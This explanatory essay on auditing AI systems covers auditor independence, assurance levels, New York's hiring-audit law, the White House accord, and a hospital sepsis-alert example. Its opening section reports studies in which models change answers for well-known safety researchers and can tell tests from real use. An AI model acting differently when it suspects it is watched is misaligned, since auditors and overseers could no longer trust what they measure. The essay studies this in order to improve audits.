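A language model may change its answers for an auditor without its owner doing anything. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues measured this in *User awareness in frontier models*, published by the nonprofit laboratory Transluce in August 2026. They created 280 user profiles in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. They placed each user's name, email address and occupation where Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, would see them.

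The model then did the same four tasks for every user. It predicted its own behaviour in a moral dilemma, estimated its chance of solving a hard problem, graded an answer, and responded to requests that might be harmful. None of the tasks involved the user's identity.

The average effects were small. Compared with ordinary users, well-known people in AI made the model 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve the problem. It also gave them grades 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. The model refused outright about as often for both groups.

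Some individual users had much larger effects on the model. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, the model's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5.0 points, and the model was 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious. For the linguist Emily Bender, a critic of the AI industry, the model was 14 points more likely to treat such a request as suspicious. Only 23 of the 280 users were safety researchers, but the five users with the largest overall effects all came from this group.

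The researchers then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Her name lowered the stated confidence of 22 models, and the drop was statistically significant for 16 of them after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. When the researchers repeated most of the study with all 280 users on another company's model, GLM-5.2, different names produced the largest shifts, so auditors cannot rely on avoiding a fixed list of names.

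These results do not show that a model hides its faults from auditors. A shift of 1.4 points is much smaller than the sampling error in many audits, such as the 6 points either way in the test of 200 septic patients, but a larger sample reduces only the sampling error. The shift is also hard to notice, because the model's reasoning mentioned who the user was in only 0.84% of the main experiment's 14,066 trials. In the comparison of models, this figure was 64% for the older GLM-4.6 and below 3% for the latest GPT and Claude models.

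Leading language models could often tell a test from a real conversation in a study of 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, described in The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*.

Auditors can measure how differently a model performs for them by submitting each case twice, once under an auditor's name and once under an ordinary user's. Suppose the auditor's name raises the error rate from 20% to 21.4%. With different cases for each name, auditors would need about 13,000 cases per name for an 80% chance of detecting the change. Using the same cases for both names would reduce this to about 2,000 cases, if the two results differed in 5% of them.

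Experts disagree about how much auditors can learn from sampling a model's real use. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who has by his own count audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it has no cue that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of real use do not reveal new problems before they happen. Auditors of a safety-critical system need both samples of real use, which show how it normally behaves, and staged tests, which cover dangers that have not yet occurred.

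The example alert's inputs do not include the tester's name, so the Transluce findings do not apply to it directly. They matter more for products built on language models, such as assistants that answer doctors' questions about patients' records. If auditors worry that invented patients' data look unusual compared with real data, they can test the alert silently on real admissions.

### Independence, payment and access to staff

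Auditors need to be close enough to a company to understand its work and independent enough to criticise it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), prioritises closeness. He calls on every company that builds the most capable AI models to host a team of outside evaluators and give them lasting access like that of employees. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

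The evaluators at Anthropic could publish their findings. The company would keep the right to remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

Chiodo, who called the proposal "extremely naive", agrees that auditors need access to staff. He told Krywko that a million documents are no more use to auditors than none if they cannot talk to the people who wrote them. But he objects to embedding auditors in the company, because those who have a desk there and go to staff drinks on Fridays come to see the employees as friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". She also expects disputes over removed information to be political and commercial rather than technical.

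The objections describe a risk that cannot yet be measured because the record at AI companies is too short. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and proposed that the law require them. A sensible compromise would be to rotate the embedded staff and have a second team, with no daily contact with the company, review their evidence. A hospital could do the same on a small scale by having a clinician from another hospital review the findings on the example alert.

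Payment creates a similar problem, because the audited company usually chooses and pays its auditor. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely than those under the usual system to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The researchers made several changes at once, so the effect of payment alone is unknown. Hospitals that use the same alert could try a similar system by paying into a common fund that assigns the auditors.

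Independent auditors are of little use if they lack the skills to do the audit. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, since it can't audit a role that none of its members could fill. This standard is hard to meet when auditing a frontier AI company, because the experts could earn far more as developers. The example alert has a smaller development team, but its auditors would still need someone who understands the hospital's laboratory data.

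### How much deception an audit rules out

Two audits of the same model can deserve very different degrees of trust. The proposal by Brundage and colleagues includes four AI Assurance Levels, which measure how confident a reader can be in an audit's conclusions. They do not measure how safe the model is, so a thorough audit could establish with high assurance that a model is dangerous.

At the first level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and take much of what the company tells them on trust. At the second, they see more confidential information, check more of the company's statements and look at the organisation as a whole. At the third, the checks are deeper and more continuous. The fourth requires continuous verification that would work even if the company were trying to deceive its auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier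 AI companies and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

The scale was designed for general-purpose models, but it also applies well to safety-critical ones. If auditors only read the supplier's test report on the example alert, they would have to trust the supplier's choice of patients, labels and arithmetic. If they ran the signed version on the hospital's own patients and compared its scores with the live log, the supplier would have far fewer ways to mislead them. An audit report should state which method the auditors used, because both could produce the same sensitivity figure.

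The levels don't determine who is fit to carry out an audit. Two Californian bills introduced in 2025 addressed that question. AB 1405 would require auditors of AI systems to register with a state agency, give the public a way to report their misconduct and set rules on their independence. SB 813, in its original form, would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Developers of certified models could then have used the certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage.

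Neither bill had become law by the end of 2025, the first year of a two-year session. Registration, the more modest idea, would mainly help customers find out who an auditor is and whether anyone has complained. Certification with legal protection would give developers a strong reason to submit to audits, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. A state would have to supervise certifiers closely for the certificates to mean much.

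### Audits without consequences

New York City has the longest-running law requiring companies to audit AI models. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers who rely heavily on automated tools in hiring or promotion to have an independent bias audit no more than a year old. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a poor selection-rate ratio and keep using the tool. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, but each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

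For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the audit reports and applicant notices required by New York City's Local Law 144. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. It is impossible to tell how many of the other employers broke the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An employer without a published audit may have no such tool, may have decided that the law does not apply, or may be ignoring it.

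A second study, *Auditing Work* (2024), helps explain the low numbers. Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for it. The law was vague on important points, including which tools it covers and what makes an auditor independent, so auditors, suppliers and employers had to settle these among themselves. Auditors also struggled to get the data they needed.

The city did little to find violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law in its first two years. The department relied mainly on complaints and received only two. It looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. When the staff made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, three-quarters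 did not reach the right place.

Relying on complaints was bound to fail, because applicants rarely know that a model scored them or how it scored others. Septic patients whom the example alert misses are in the same position. Penalties are stronger in safety-critical industries than in hiring, however. A supplier generally cannot sell a medical device without authorisation, and regulators can order recalls or limit where a system may operate, as California did when it barred Waymo's cars from freeways. Volkswagen paid more than $30 billion in fines, settlements and repairs. But regulators can apply these penalties only if someone detects the failure.

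### The White House accord and the law in Illinois

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the most prominent new commitment to outside audits, has no legal penalties. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which later reports list under SpaceX. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

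*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks on the most capable models. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use. An internal team verifies that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems. The accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding, and its text leaves open whether the measures should eventually become law.

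According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, each company has since committed to hire an external auditor, form the internal team and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by the end of January 2027, and the board committees should also aim to have met by then. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, and the pledges remain voluntary.

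The accord also does not define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls it now assesses, or agree on a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai's company sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, but anyone can confirm these omissions in the accord's text. Anthropic, which expects to be audited, also calls on governments and industry in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* to set standards for independent evaluators and make sure they have funding and access to models.

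Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). From January 2028, the law requires frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. The summaries give outsiders something to examine, but New York's experience suggests that the publication requirement will achieve little unless the state checks who has failed to publish.

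The accord and the Illinois law concern frontier models, so neither gives the example hospital any rights over the supplier of its sepsis alert. The hospital has to set the consequences in its contract. It could treat a missing or late audit report as a failed audit, require the supplier to correct serious findings by a fixed date, and stop paying if the supplier misses that date. It should also name someone in the hospital who can restrict or switch off the alert without the supplier's consent.
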